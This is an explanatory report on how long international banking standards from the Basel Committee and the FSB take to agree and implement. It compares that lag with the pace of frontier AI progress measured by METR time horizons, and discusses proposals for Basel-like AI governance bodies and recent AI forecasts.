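# Implementation lag of international consensus standards compared with the pace of AI progress

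## How international standard-setting networks work and where their time goes

International banking standards come from standard-setting networks, which are groups of national authorities that agree on common rules without a treaty and rely on their members to enact them. Two of the best known are the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets the standards for banks, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation for the G20 group of large economies. Both decide by consensus, meaning broad agreement with no sustained objection, rather than by vote. The implementation lag is the time between regulators recognising a problem and a rule about it coming into force for banks, and it usually lasts years. This lag now matters outside banking because several authors have proposed similar bodies for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models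 at a given time, and those models change a good deal within a year.

### The Basel Committee, its overseers and the FSB

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10) countries set up the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after the failure of the West German bank Bankhaus Herstatt disrupted currency and banking markets. The Committee says it has since grown to 45 institutions from 28 jurisdictions. Its members are central banks and bank supervisors, which send officials such as a deputy governor or a head of banking supervision. These officials answer to the Group of Central Bank Governors and Heads of Supervision (GHOS), which is in effect made up of their superiors. Under the Committee's *Charter*, GHOS endorses major decisions and appoints the chair.

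The FSB, which took its present form in 2009, has a broader membership that includes central banks, finance ministries, securities regulators, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the Basel Committee. The FSB's *Organisational Structure and Governance* says its decision-making Plenary has 59 representatives from 25 jurisdictions, plus 14 from international bodies, and its secretariat has only 40 people. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, chairs the FSB. It looks for weaknesses in the financial system, coordinates the specialised standard-setters and checks whether countries have done what they agreed to. It leaves detailed bank rules to the Basel Committee.

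Neither body can make law. The Basel Committee's decisions have no legal force, and Article 23 of the FSB's *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) rules out any legal rights or obligations. International rules agreed on this basis are called soft law. A supervisor can fine a bank for breaching the national rule that copies a Basel standard, but not for breaching the standard itself.

Members enact the standards anyway, partly because they promised to when they joined and partly because deviating harms them. *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Post-crisis International Governance* (2023) describes three such harms, which are lost credibility in later negotiations, suspicion from investors who read a deviation as weakness, and extra demands that foreign regulators may place on the deviating country's banks. Since 2012 the Committee has added to the pressure by publishing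 peer reviews that grade each member from "compliant" to "non-compliant".

The same chapter lists speed among the advantages of soft law. This is true of the international text, which no parliament has to ratify. But each country still has to make its own rules afterwards, and a good part of the lag occurs at that stage.

### What the rules are about

Much of the Basel Committee's work concerns bank capital, which is the money a bank has from its owners, through shares and retained profits, and does not have to pay back. When loans go bad, this money absorbs the losses before depositors or other lenders lose anything.

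Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and investments, each multiplied by a percentage that reflects its risk. The percentage may be 0% for a safe government bond and 100% for an ordinary company loan.

A minimum capital ratio is the lowest ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets that regulators allow. Basel I, the first Basel accord, set it at 8% in 1988.

Suppose a bank has €600 million of company loans with a risk weight of 100% and €400 million of mortgages with a risk weight of 50%. Its risk-weighted assets are 600 + 200 = €800 million, and at 8% it needs €64 million of capital. If negotiators raise the mortgage weight to 75%, its risk-weighted assets rise to €900 million and it needs €72 million, which is €8 million more for the same loans. A country whose banks lend mostly against houses therefore has good reason to argue about that percentage, and a full accord contains many such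 numbers.

### Five stages and one sum

Implementation lag is easier to study in pieces, because different people control each piece.

Recognition runs from the first official notice of a problem to the decision to write a standard about it. Agreement runs from that decision to the published international text, and covers the drafting, the public consultation and the bargaining among members. Next comes transposition, in which each jurisdiction turns the text into national law or regulation. Phase-in is the period over which the enacted rule gradually takes full effect. Later revision, the fifth stage, begins when events have overtaken the rule. For a single rule the lag L is then:

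L = recognition + agreement + transposition + phase-in

The total excludes revision because each revision starts the process again. An amended Basel text has no more legal force than the original, so members must agree it, write it into their own rules and phase it in. Banks keep following the old version in the meantime.

For Basel I, L was a little over ten years, counting from 1982, when Mexico announced that it could not service its debts, to the end of 1992, the deadline for banks to comply. The Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s made the Committee worry that the capital ratios of the main international banks were falling just as their risks grew. It published a consultative paper in December 1987, the G10 governors approved the accord, and banks received it in July 1988. Recognition and agreement together took about six years, of which only the last seven months came after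 the public draft. Transposition and phase-in took about four and a half more years, and faster agreement would not have shortened them.

The starting date is a judgement, and dating the Committee's concern to 1984 would give a shorter lag. The later dates are firmer because each is documented. They also differ by country, so L has one value for Japan and another for the United States, and the network cannot compel the slower country to move faster. The plea that "the time has long come to just get it done" appears in a speech on the current round of reforms, published by the BIS (the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts both secretariats in Basel).

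How long a revision takes depends heavily on how much it reopens. The Committee first amended Basel I in November 1991, more than a year before the accord's original deadline. In April 1995 it changed the treatment of netting, the offsetting of claims between two parties to derivatives contracts, with effect from the end of that year. A capital charge for market risk, meaning losses from price movements, went through two rounds of consultation before the Committee issued it in January 1996, and banks then had until the end of 1997. Replacing the whole accord took longer. The Committee proposed a successor in June 1999 and published it, as Basel II, in June 2004, and members adopted it on varying timescales. A consensus body can therefore act within a year on a narrow technical point, but this one took five years to revise the basic method of measuring risk, not counting the time countries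 needed to write the new rules into law.

### The older idea that law trails technology

Complaints about slow rules long predate frontier AI. The standard statement is in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. In a passage quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he argues that while society can still control a technology, too little is known about its harms to justify doing so, and by the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow". His example was the car, whose design or use would have been easy to change in 1908, when nobody could have foreseen what it would do to city air. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that this knowledge comes late because a technology's effects show only once people have built it into products, deployed it at scale and arranged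 their affairs around it.

Genus and Stirling complain that writers constantly cite Collingridge's dilemma but mostly ignore his advice for dealing with it. He recommended favoring technologies and decisions that people can correct later, keeping several options open, and avoiding dependence on a few very large, capital-intensive units.

The related "pacing problem" is associated above all with the American law professor Gary Marchant. Marchant told ASU News, in *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), that it is what happens when "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, makes the fuller argument that technology is speeding up, as the exponential growth of computing power and DNA sequencing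 shows, while legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower over recent decades. In one of Marchant's examples, the US Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to update the ozone standard periodically, but in the same statute tied certain clean-air obligations to the existing standard, with no allowance for a new one.

*The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) treats the pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma as the same idea in different words. They overlap but call for different remedies. A faster legislature would ease the pacing problem, which is about speed, but could worsen Collingridge's first difficulty, which is about knowledge, by fixing a rule before anyone understands what needs regulating. Of the terms in the sum, the pacing problem mostly concerns agreement, transposition and phase-in, while Collingridge's dilemma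 concerns recognition and also revision, since a rule written in ignorance will need correcting. Cutting L therefore helps most where rules are easy to revise.

Marchant's remedies include expedited rule-making, sunset clauses that make a law expire on a set date, compulsory periodic reviews, and broad principles in place of detailed rules. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Marchant adapts Churchill's remark about democracy, calling soft law for AI perhaps the worst form of governance except for all the others. Basel I complicates that recommendation because it was soft law and still took about a decade. Soft law is quick when firms can follow it directly, but much slower when 28 jurisdictions must first turn it into hard law.

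### Proposals for a Basel Committee or an FSB for AI

The financial model has nonetheless attracted people who think about governing AI. In 2023 Ian Bremmer, founder of the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a "techno-prudential" approach. According to One World Trust's *Beyond the Paradox*, a scientific panel would advise governments, a second mechanism would manage tensions among the major AI powers, above all the United States and China, and a "Geotechnology Stability Board" would deal with AI risks much as the FSB deals with financial ones.

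Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023) supports the analogy by describing global financial oversight, generously, as largely above normal politics because everyone recognises its importance as a public good. *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Post-crisis International Governance* instead describes members defending the competitiveness of their own banks and reaching compromises that weaken the standards.

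More recently, Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, compared frontier AI governance with bank regulation before the 2008 crisis. Mehta sees the same two gaps in both. Finding a risk does not mean that anyone acts on it, and reviewing models one at a time misses risks that build up across the industry. Mehta proposes an early-warning and response system that draws on Basel III, the bank standards that followed the crisis. It would cover the systems that AI companies use internally rather than the products they release. Adopters could use this content from bank regulation without also adopting its procedure.

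By July 2026, another model drawn from financial regulation was under discussion in the United States. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, the AI industry and the administration could soon converge on a body like FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. A national body would not have to wait for international agreement, but it would not bind anyone abroad.

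*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that rapid progress will make it hard for an international AI organisation to set standards that keep up with the risks. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and finds that those who want firm limits on AI development mostly want treaties. Others think treaties are infeasible in the near future because of geopolitical rivalry and slow negotiation and ratification, and would rely on soft law and existing institutions. The review also reports a suggestion by the researcher Kristina Fort that AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, write standards themselves. Fort expects them to work faster than the established international standards organisations, though other countries may see the results as less legitimate.

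The closest look at Basel as a precedent for AI is *Scaling and Sustaining Standards*, a case study that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy sponsored. Its author spent about six weeks on the research, interviewed people with relevant expertise and called the full report "fairly scrappy", so it is best read as informed opinion. Its main finding is that consensus takes many years, but members who have spent a long time shaping a standard mostly adopt it. The author thinks this is why the Committee needs to do little about compliance after publication. That last point is doubtful, because the Committee has run formal reviews of its members' compliance since 2012, and many academics and regulators regard uneven national enforcement as the system's biggest failing.

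The author was less confident about the conclusions for AI. Early bank failures had pushed regulators towards agreement, and a Basel-like effort on AI would probably do worse without many non-catastrophic warnings of its own. Consensus also takes too long to form for anyone to rely on standards to delay AI timelines, the dates by which people expect very advanced systems. The author was unenthusiastic about pushing for Basel-like AI standards in the near term without much more groundwork, but saw an immediate use for voluntary standards, chiefly to build up the people, agenda and infrastructure that later standards would need.

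## How much frontier AI changes while a standard is being written

Negotiating mortgage risk weights for five years does little harm if mortgages change little in that time. Frontier AI models change far more in five years. The best-known estimate of this pace comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. The doubling time is how long this horizon takes to double.

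### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by timing people. It gives a set of tasks, most of them in software, to people with the relevant skills, and takes the average time of those who succeed as the length of each task. Where nobody succeeds, it estimates the length. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task. One way to write such a curve is:

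P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, P(t) is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, for any β.

A model with a four-hour horizon and a β of 1 has a 20% chance of completing a 16-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task. A four-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the model can reliably complete four hours of work. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points to the same gap in METR's results between the tasks that models complete half the time and the much shorter ones they complete 80% of the time. The horizon also measures how long a task takes a person, and the model may finish it much faster.

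METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height. If the points fall along a straight line, the doubling time is constant.

When Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR published the first such plot in March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about an hour, and the doubling time was seven months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and found that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months takes nearly five doublings, or one every 4.2 months. This is only a rough check, because the two horizons come from different sets of tasks, but 4.2 months is much closer to the new estimate than to the old one.

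### Converting a lag into doublings

If the time horizon doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) over a lag of L months. The table shows this factor for three periods, using both the 2025 and 2026 estimates of D.

| Lag | Example | Growth if D = 7 months | Growth if D = 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | One year | 3.3 times | 10 times (3.3 doublings) |
| 27 months | Lehman Brothers' failure to the Basel III text | 14 times | 180 times (7.5 doublings) |
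| 60 months | Basel II's first proposal to its release | 380 times | 100,000 times (nearly 17 doublings) |

Starting from 27 hours, the horizon would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, after a year at the current pace. It would reach almost two and a half working years after 27 months and roughly 1,400 working years after 60 months. The 60-month figure illustrates scale and is not a forecast. Nobody could time a person on a task that long, and there is no evidence that the trend would hold for 17 more doublings. Both Basel periods (27 and 60 months) also exclude transposition and phase-in.

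The result depends heavily on the doubling time, D. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. An error of 10% either way hardly matters over one year, when growth would be between 8 and 13 times, but over five years the range widens to between 36,000 and 376,000 times. The formula is therefore informative for lags of a year or two, but for lags as long as Basel's it shows little more than that the change would be very large.

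Errors in the horizons themselves affect the comparison less. The same reanalysis found that a systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. That shift amounts to about 1.2 doublings, or four months of progress, and leaves the pace unchanged.

By the same formula, a rule that stays usable while the horizon grows by a factor F must be in force within D × log₂F months of when its drafters last looked at the technology. With D at 3.6 months, a rule that can withstand tenfold growth has 12 months and one that can withstand hundredfold growth has 24, so making a rule ten times more tolerant gives its drafters only one more year.

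### How far the comparison holds

METR's tasks are mostly software problems with answers a computer can check. AI companies can train models directly on such problems through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. The research group Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

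METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A banking or medical regulator cannot infer from the software trend alone how fast AI is improving at advising customers or diagnosing patients.

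*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Naam (2026), compares estimates derived from METR's trend with data from inside two AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimated task lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI saw in its own work and 41 times longer than Google saw. A gap of 33 times is about five doublings. If the gap stayed constant, real work would trail the benchmark by about 18 months but improve just as fast, so a regulator would gain those 18 months only once. However, Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the trend predicted. If that continues, the doubling time for real work is longer than 3.6 months, and every figure in the right-hand column of the table is too high for real work.

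Time horizons are also getting harder to measure, because models keep becoming too capable for the test tasks. METR's February progress report (METR, 2026) said that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. METR had expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 the month before, but only 31 of those took eight hours or longer. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that this left a wide range of uncertainty for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current pace, that interval covers more than a year of progress.

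Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by early March she thought that guess was much too low. The harder tasks in the November update help measure the longest horizons, but METR will soon need even longer tasks.

The amount of improvement needed to double a time horizon also varies. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This mostly affects the older part of the trend, because leading models passed 30 minutes long ago, and above that point each doubling adds about the same amount of difficulty.

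A larger problem for regulators is that risk may not rise in proportion to the length of the tasks a model can complete. Suppose that finding a certain kind of security flaw takes an expert six hours. A model whose horizon grows from one hour to three may add little to that danger, the next two doublings may add most of it, and further growth may add almost nothing. The harm also depends on who can use the model and what safeguards it has. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had used time horizons to predict when AI would replace a company's programmers, but could not say which horizon corresponded to that point, or whether any finite one did. Regulators have the same difficulty in determining which horizon makes a model dangerous.

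Some rules do not age at this rate. A duty to report serious incidents within a fixed number of days applies equally well to a model with a one-hour horizon and one with a 27-hour horizon. Officials may have to revise what counts as an incident, but not every four months. A rule requiring a person to check each step of an AI system's work ages much faster, because it is easy to follow when the work would take a person an hour but very burdensome when it would take several weeks. A list of required tests also becomes outdated once every new model passes them.

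### Whether capability or adoption sets the deadline

A rapidly growing time horizon leaves regulators short of time only if new abilities soon affect the world. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change, more than capability, will limit how fast society changes. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), arguing that in some fields use lags decades behind invention, largely for safety reasons.

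On this view, regulators who oversee particular uses of AI have years to respond. A medicines agency does not need a new rule for every model, because hospitals cannot adopt models that fast and the agency controls part of the delay. Even a standard that took five years to write could arrive in time for much of what it covers. The argument is less reassuring about misuse, since criminals can use a capable model without waiting for an institution to adopt it. Kapoor and colleagues expect such models to remain widely available, which is one reason they want society to make resilience central to its defences.

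Several forecasters revised their forecasts in the opposite direction in the same month, largely because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can only partly check the conclusion.

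If progress were twice as fast, the doubling time would halve and the growth over any given lag would be squared, so tenfold growth in a year would become hundredfold. The 3.6-month doubling time may already include some of the speed-up, though, so it would be wrong just to halve it.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, drew the strongest conclusions. The forecasters all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance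 of such a large AI-driven speed-up by November at under 4%. Progress was faster than they had predicted, but that error is also a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact dates.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel previously thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

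These forecasts leave very little time for a consensus standard. If a network began work in December 2026 and moved as fast as the Basel Committee did after Lehman's failure, it would publish a text in March 2029. At the pace of Basel II, it would publish at the end of 2031. Regulators who believed the forecasts would have to rely mostly on existing rules or slow the technology down. Lifland and colleagues favour slowing it down, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. That would lengthen D in the formula instead of shortening L.

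The two camps disagree mainly about whether AI can take over AI research, and less about its capability in general. The delays that slow a hospital's adoption of AI are much shorter in AI research, because the companies that build the models are also the first to use them. Kapoor and colleagues object that most tests of automated research use tasks with easily checked answers. In their own first open-ended trials, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. METR's finding about Anthropic is harder to dismiss, because it concerns the company's overall rate of progress rather than its models' scores on isolated tasks. Both results can be true if AI greatly speeds up research while people still choose what to study. Regulators would then have less time to act, even without a fully automated researcher.

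Some well-informed people expect a longer wait. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that researcher Ege Erdil sees around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which would leave time even for a process as slow as Basel I. But his estimate still implies about a one-in-five chance that such AI arrives before a standard drafted at Basel III's pace is published.

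## How the Basel Committee negotiates a standard, and why it takes years

The time needed to negotiate a consensus standard for AI would depend partly on how much of the Basel Committee's procedure the negotiators had to repeat. The public record of that procedure is unusually good for the final Basel III reforms. For *Bank Capital Reforms* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, analysed nearly 600 internal documents from the American agencies on the Committee. The documents run from January 2011, just after the Committee issued its first Basel III package, to January 2019.

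Much of the negotiation in those eight years concerned banks' own risk models. A large bank can calculate its risk-weighted assets using risk weights fixed by regulators (the standardised approach) or, within limits, its own risk estimates (the internal model approach), which often give it a lower capital requirement. In 2013 the Committee concluded that internal models had made banks' capital ratios hard to compare, and it set out to restrict the models.

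### From work plan to endorsement

The full Committee begins by writing a work plan that sets the priorities for each reform. In one early plan, it directed members to write credit-risk standards that constrained internal models. The Policy Development Group, a body of senior officials chaired by the Committee's Secretary General, then creates working groups and temporary task forces, where specialists from the member agencies draft the text. Their drafts go through the Policy Development Group and the full Committee to GHOS, which must endorse a standard before the Committee publishes it.

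Members decide by consensus at every level. If a working group cannot agree, it either sends the Policy Development Group a set of options or asks for guidance. The Policy Development Group, the parent Committee and GHOS can each send a draft back for more work.

Sending a draft back can delay it by months because the groups that review it meet infrequently. The GAO found that the Policy Development Group and the parent Committee met at least once a quarter, typically in successive months, while GHOS met only once or twice a year. A draft that the parent Committee sends back in March may have to wait until June for another review, and one that GHOS sends back may wait six months or more. Specialists keep working between meetings, but four returns can still take a year.

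Members reach consensus more easily on a draft than on a final rule. American officials told the GAO that members sometimes agree to publish a proposal without supporting everything in it, because publication commits them only to hearing comments. The harder disagreements can therefore remain unresolved until late in the process.

### Impact studies and consultations

A quantitative impact study estimates how a proposal would change banks' capital requirements. Banks volunteer data on a common template, and national authorities pass it on. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, first removes the names of American banks. Teams drawn from the Committee's members then apply the existing and proposed risk weights to the same loans and compare the results. Negotiators can then see which kinds of bank would need more capital, and how much more.

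A consultative document is a proposal published for anyone to comment on, usually with the results of any relevant impact study. The Committee issued 13 of them for the final reforms and received about 750 letters. Working groups summarised the letters and suggested changes to the Policy Development Group. Some parts of the package went through this process more than once. The rules on operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, lawsuits and failed systems, took two consultative documents and at least two impact studies.

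One round of study and comment on Basel II took a year. The Basel Committee's third impact study began on 1 October 2002, and banks had until 20 December to send in their results (Basel Committee, 2002). A consultative paper, *The New Basel Capital Accord* (2003), followed on 29 April 2003, with comments due by 31 July. The Committee met in Madrid on 10 October to decide how to respond, and it still had to revise the text.

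### Two ways out of a deadlock

When the parent Committee or GHOS cannot reach consensus, it can allow national discretion, which lets each jurisdiction choose among alternatives the members have agreed on. The GAO's main example is the treatment of credit ratings, which are agencies' published opinions of how likely a borrower is to default. Most members let banks use ratings to set risk weights, but the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US reform law after the financial crisis, bars American regulators from allowing this.

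In December 2014 the Committee proposed dropping credit ratings for everyone. Many commenters objected, so it brought them back a year later, and the final standard contains one method with ratings and another without. Under the method without ratings, a company loan normally has a risk weight of 100%. The weight falls to 65% if the bank judges the company well able to pay its debts and the company or its parent has securities on a public exchange. For a €100 million loan and an 8% minimum ratio, that reduces the capital requirement from €8 million to €5.2 million. Even after agreeing to use different methods, members had to settle on the lower weight. The Committee had first proposed 75%. Federal Reserve officials told the GAO that the Committee found 65% more comparable to the results in countries that use ratings.

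National discretion also weakens the standard. The Committee's 2013 discussion paper listed it among the reasons risk-weighted assets varied so much between banks, a problem the final reforms were meant to fix. Yet the reforms allow more discretion. For example, a bank's operational-risk requirement normally depends partly on its past losses, but a national regulator can remove that part of the calculation for every bank in its jurisdiction.

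The other option is to leave the old rule in place, as the Committee did with government debt. Members could not agree on new risk weights, so in December 2017 they published only a discussion paper. Banks lend heavily to their own governments, and a higher risk weight could make that borrowing more expensive, which probably helps explain the disagreement. This approach kept the dispute from delaying the rest of the package but left the problem unsolved.

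### Basel II, from 1998 to 2004

The Basel Committee released Basel II in June 2004 after what it called "almost six years of intensive preparation". That count includes work done before the first proposal, which appeared five years before the release. McDonough (1998), in *Issues for the Basle Accord*, a speech given while he chaired the Committee, said that members had decided in July 1998 to review Basel I. The full agreement stage, from that decision to publication, lasted five years and eleven months.

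McDonough wanted significant progress within one to two years, and a flaw in Basel I gave him reason to hurry. The standard applied the same risk weight to every company loan, however safe the company, so banks had an incentive to package and sell their safest loans, which required more capital than their risk justified, and keep the riskier ones. He warned that such strategies were becoming cheaper and were eroding the standard.

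The Committee published its *Consultative paper on a new capital adequacy framework* in June 1999 and a much larger second draft, *Basel II*, in January 2001. According to GlobalCapital's *Not So Fast, Banks Tell Basel On Risk Capital Plan*, the Committee then expected to finish the text within the year. The table shows what happened to that target.

| Date of announcement | Target for the final text | Target for the rules to start |
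|---|---|---|
| January 2001 | End of 2001 | 2004 |
| June 2001 | During 2002 | 2005 |
| July 2002 | Fourth quarter of 2003 | End of 2006 |
| October 2003 | Mid-2004 | No new date |
| May 2004 | End of June 2004 | End of 2006, or end of 2007 for the most advanced approaches |

Between January 2001 and October 2003, a period of 33 months, the finishing date moved back by 30 months.

The first postponement followed more than 250 comments on the second draft. In its *Update on the New Basel Capital Accord* (2001), the Committee accepted that it had to lower several proposed requirements, including those for loans to small and medium-sized firms. Some banks had also wanted more time. One bank's lawyer told GlobalCapital that understanding the draft was like trying to get your arms around "Jello", and an industry association planned to ask for a later start.

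In December 2001 the Committee added what it called a "quality assurance" phase. It had planned to run an impact study during the next consultation, but decided to do the study first so that commenters would have better figures. It predicted in *Progress towards completion of the new Basel Capital Accord* (2001) that this extra review would not be lengthy, but the next consultative paper came out 16 months later. Regulators said getting the impact study right was a major reason for moving the accord's start to late 2006, according to *QIS3 survey delay puts back Basle II accord to 2006*.

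Members also used those months to negotiate. In July 2002 they agreed to cut the capital requirement for loans to smaller companies by up to 20% and to let national supervisors exempt smaller domestic borrowers from an adjustment for the length of their loans. The Committee justified these changes by citing the different risks of small firms and the characteristics of national markets. The changes were also concessions that a country with many small companies would value.

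The final delay, of about six months, came partly from replacing a compromise that had allowed the 2003 draft to go ahead. Banks expect some loans to fail every year and set money aside for those losses, while capital is meant to absorb losses beyond that. The draft required capital for both expected and unexpected losses, because members had different accounting rules and different powers over what banks set aside. After more than 200 comments and further research, the Committee announced in *Basel II* (2003) that capital requirements would cover only unexpected losses. A bank that had set aside too little for its expected losses would have to deduct the shortfall from its capital.

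Members settled the remaining issues in May 2004, except for the size of one scaling factor. They wanted total capital in the banking system to stay roughly the same, so much of the negotiation had been about which banks and loans would need more and which less. In *Consensus achieved on Basel II proposals* (2004), the Committee said that it would correct the total later, if necessary, by multiplying the calculated requirements by this factor. Its best estimate was 1.06, which would turn a requirement of €100 million into €106 million. The Committee could publish without waiting for the final number, which it would set after banks had run the old and new calculations side by side.

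The later drafts also gave national supervisors more freedom. *The Global Implementation of Basel II* notes that the 2004 text relaxed the timetable, acknowledged the problems that different supervisors faced, and replaced the word "Accord" in its title with "International Convergence". Members agreed more easily partly because the text required less uniformity.

### Basel II and the 2007–09 crisis in the United States

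American regulators could now base their own rule on the published text, but they took another three years to agree among themselves. In July 2007 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC, which insures bank deposits) and two other agencies announced in *Banking Agencies Reach Agreement on Basel II Implementation* (2007) that they had resolved their main differences. They issued the final rule on 7 December 2007, and it took effect on 1 April 2008, according to the FDIC's *Risk-Based Capital Rules* (2007). By then the financial crisis was well under way, and Lehman Brothers failed less than six months later.

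Even then, the rule did not immediately change how much capital banks had to hold. In *Basel II in the United States*, Eubanks (2008) expected it to be compulsory for 11 of the largest banks. Before a bank could use the new calculations to set its actual requirements, it had to complete a satisfactory trial, known as a parallel run. Regulators let a group of banks begin using them in February 2014 (*Agencies permit certain banking organizations to begin using advanced approaches framework*, 2014). Wells Fargo, one of the country's largest banks, had to wait until the second quarter of 2015 (Federal Reserve, 2015). American commercial banks therefore went through the crisis under capital rules based on Basel I.

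An American rule took effect nearly ten years after the July 1998 decision, and banks did not use the new calculations for their requirements until more than fifteen years after it. The delay may have done less harm than its length would suggest. The Committee had designed Basel II to leave total capital roughly unchanged while setting lower requirements for banks that used advanced models. It now says it was apparent even before Lehman collapsed that Basel II needed fundamental strengthening. If the United States had started earlier, some banks might have held less capital just before they needed it.

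### Why the market-risk rules took until 2019

The crisis also showed that the rules for market risk were too weak. In July 2009 the Committee strengthened the rules for the trading book, the assets a bank holds for short-term resale or to profit from price changes. It knew these changes did not fix everything, so it began a wider review.

In May 2012 the Committee consulted on where to draw the line between the trading book and a bank's other assets. It proposed a standardised method in 2013, but commenters considered the method too burdensome. In 2014 the Committee suggested an alternative based on sensitivities, which measure how much an asset's value changes when, say, an interest rate moves slightly. American banks preferred this because they already used similar methods in their stress tests.

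The standardised method was supposed to be a credible fallback for a bank that could not use its own model. A 2015 impact study found that it produced capital charges close to nine times higher than internal models did, so a trading desk that lost permission to use its model could have seen its capital requirement rise sharply. The Committee adjusted the method and published a final standard in January 2016.

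That standard still had a faulty test. To use an internal model, a trading desk must show that the model's predicted profits and losses over the previous 250 trading days stayed close to a simplified version of the desk's actual results. Monitoring and comments from banks raised concerns that the test's measures missed some of the models' weaknesses. In 2018 the Committee proposed two replacements. One checks how closely the predicted and actual figures move together, and the other checks whether their distributions are similar.

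The Committee then chose the pass marks. The 2018 proposal required a correlation of 0.825, where 1 is a perfect match, and the final version lowered this to 0.80. The limit on the difference between the two distributions rose from 0.083 to 0.09. Desks that fell just short could keep their models if the bank held extra capital, which avoided a sudden jump in requirements. The Committee reissued the whole standard in January 2019, nine and a half years after its first revision and three years after declaring it final.

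### Delay for information and delay for bargaining

The 2015 market-risk study is a clear case of a delay that improved a rule. Before any bank had to use the fallback, members learned that it did not work. The Committee moved Basel II's third impact study ahead of the consultation for a similar reason, although members also used the extra time to bargain over small-company loans.

The output floor is the best example of delay from bargaining. It limits how much a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using internal models. Under the final rule, a bank's risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standardised approaches would give. In March 2016 the Committee was considering floors from 60% to 90%. A bank with €60 billion of risk-weighted assets under its own models and €100 billion under the standardised approaches would need €4.8 billion of capital at an 8% minimum ratio.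 A 60% floor would leave that unchanged, while a 72.5% floor would raise it to €5.8 billion and a 90% floor to €7.2 billion.

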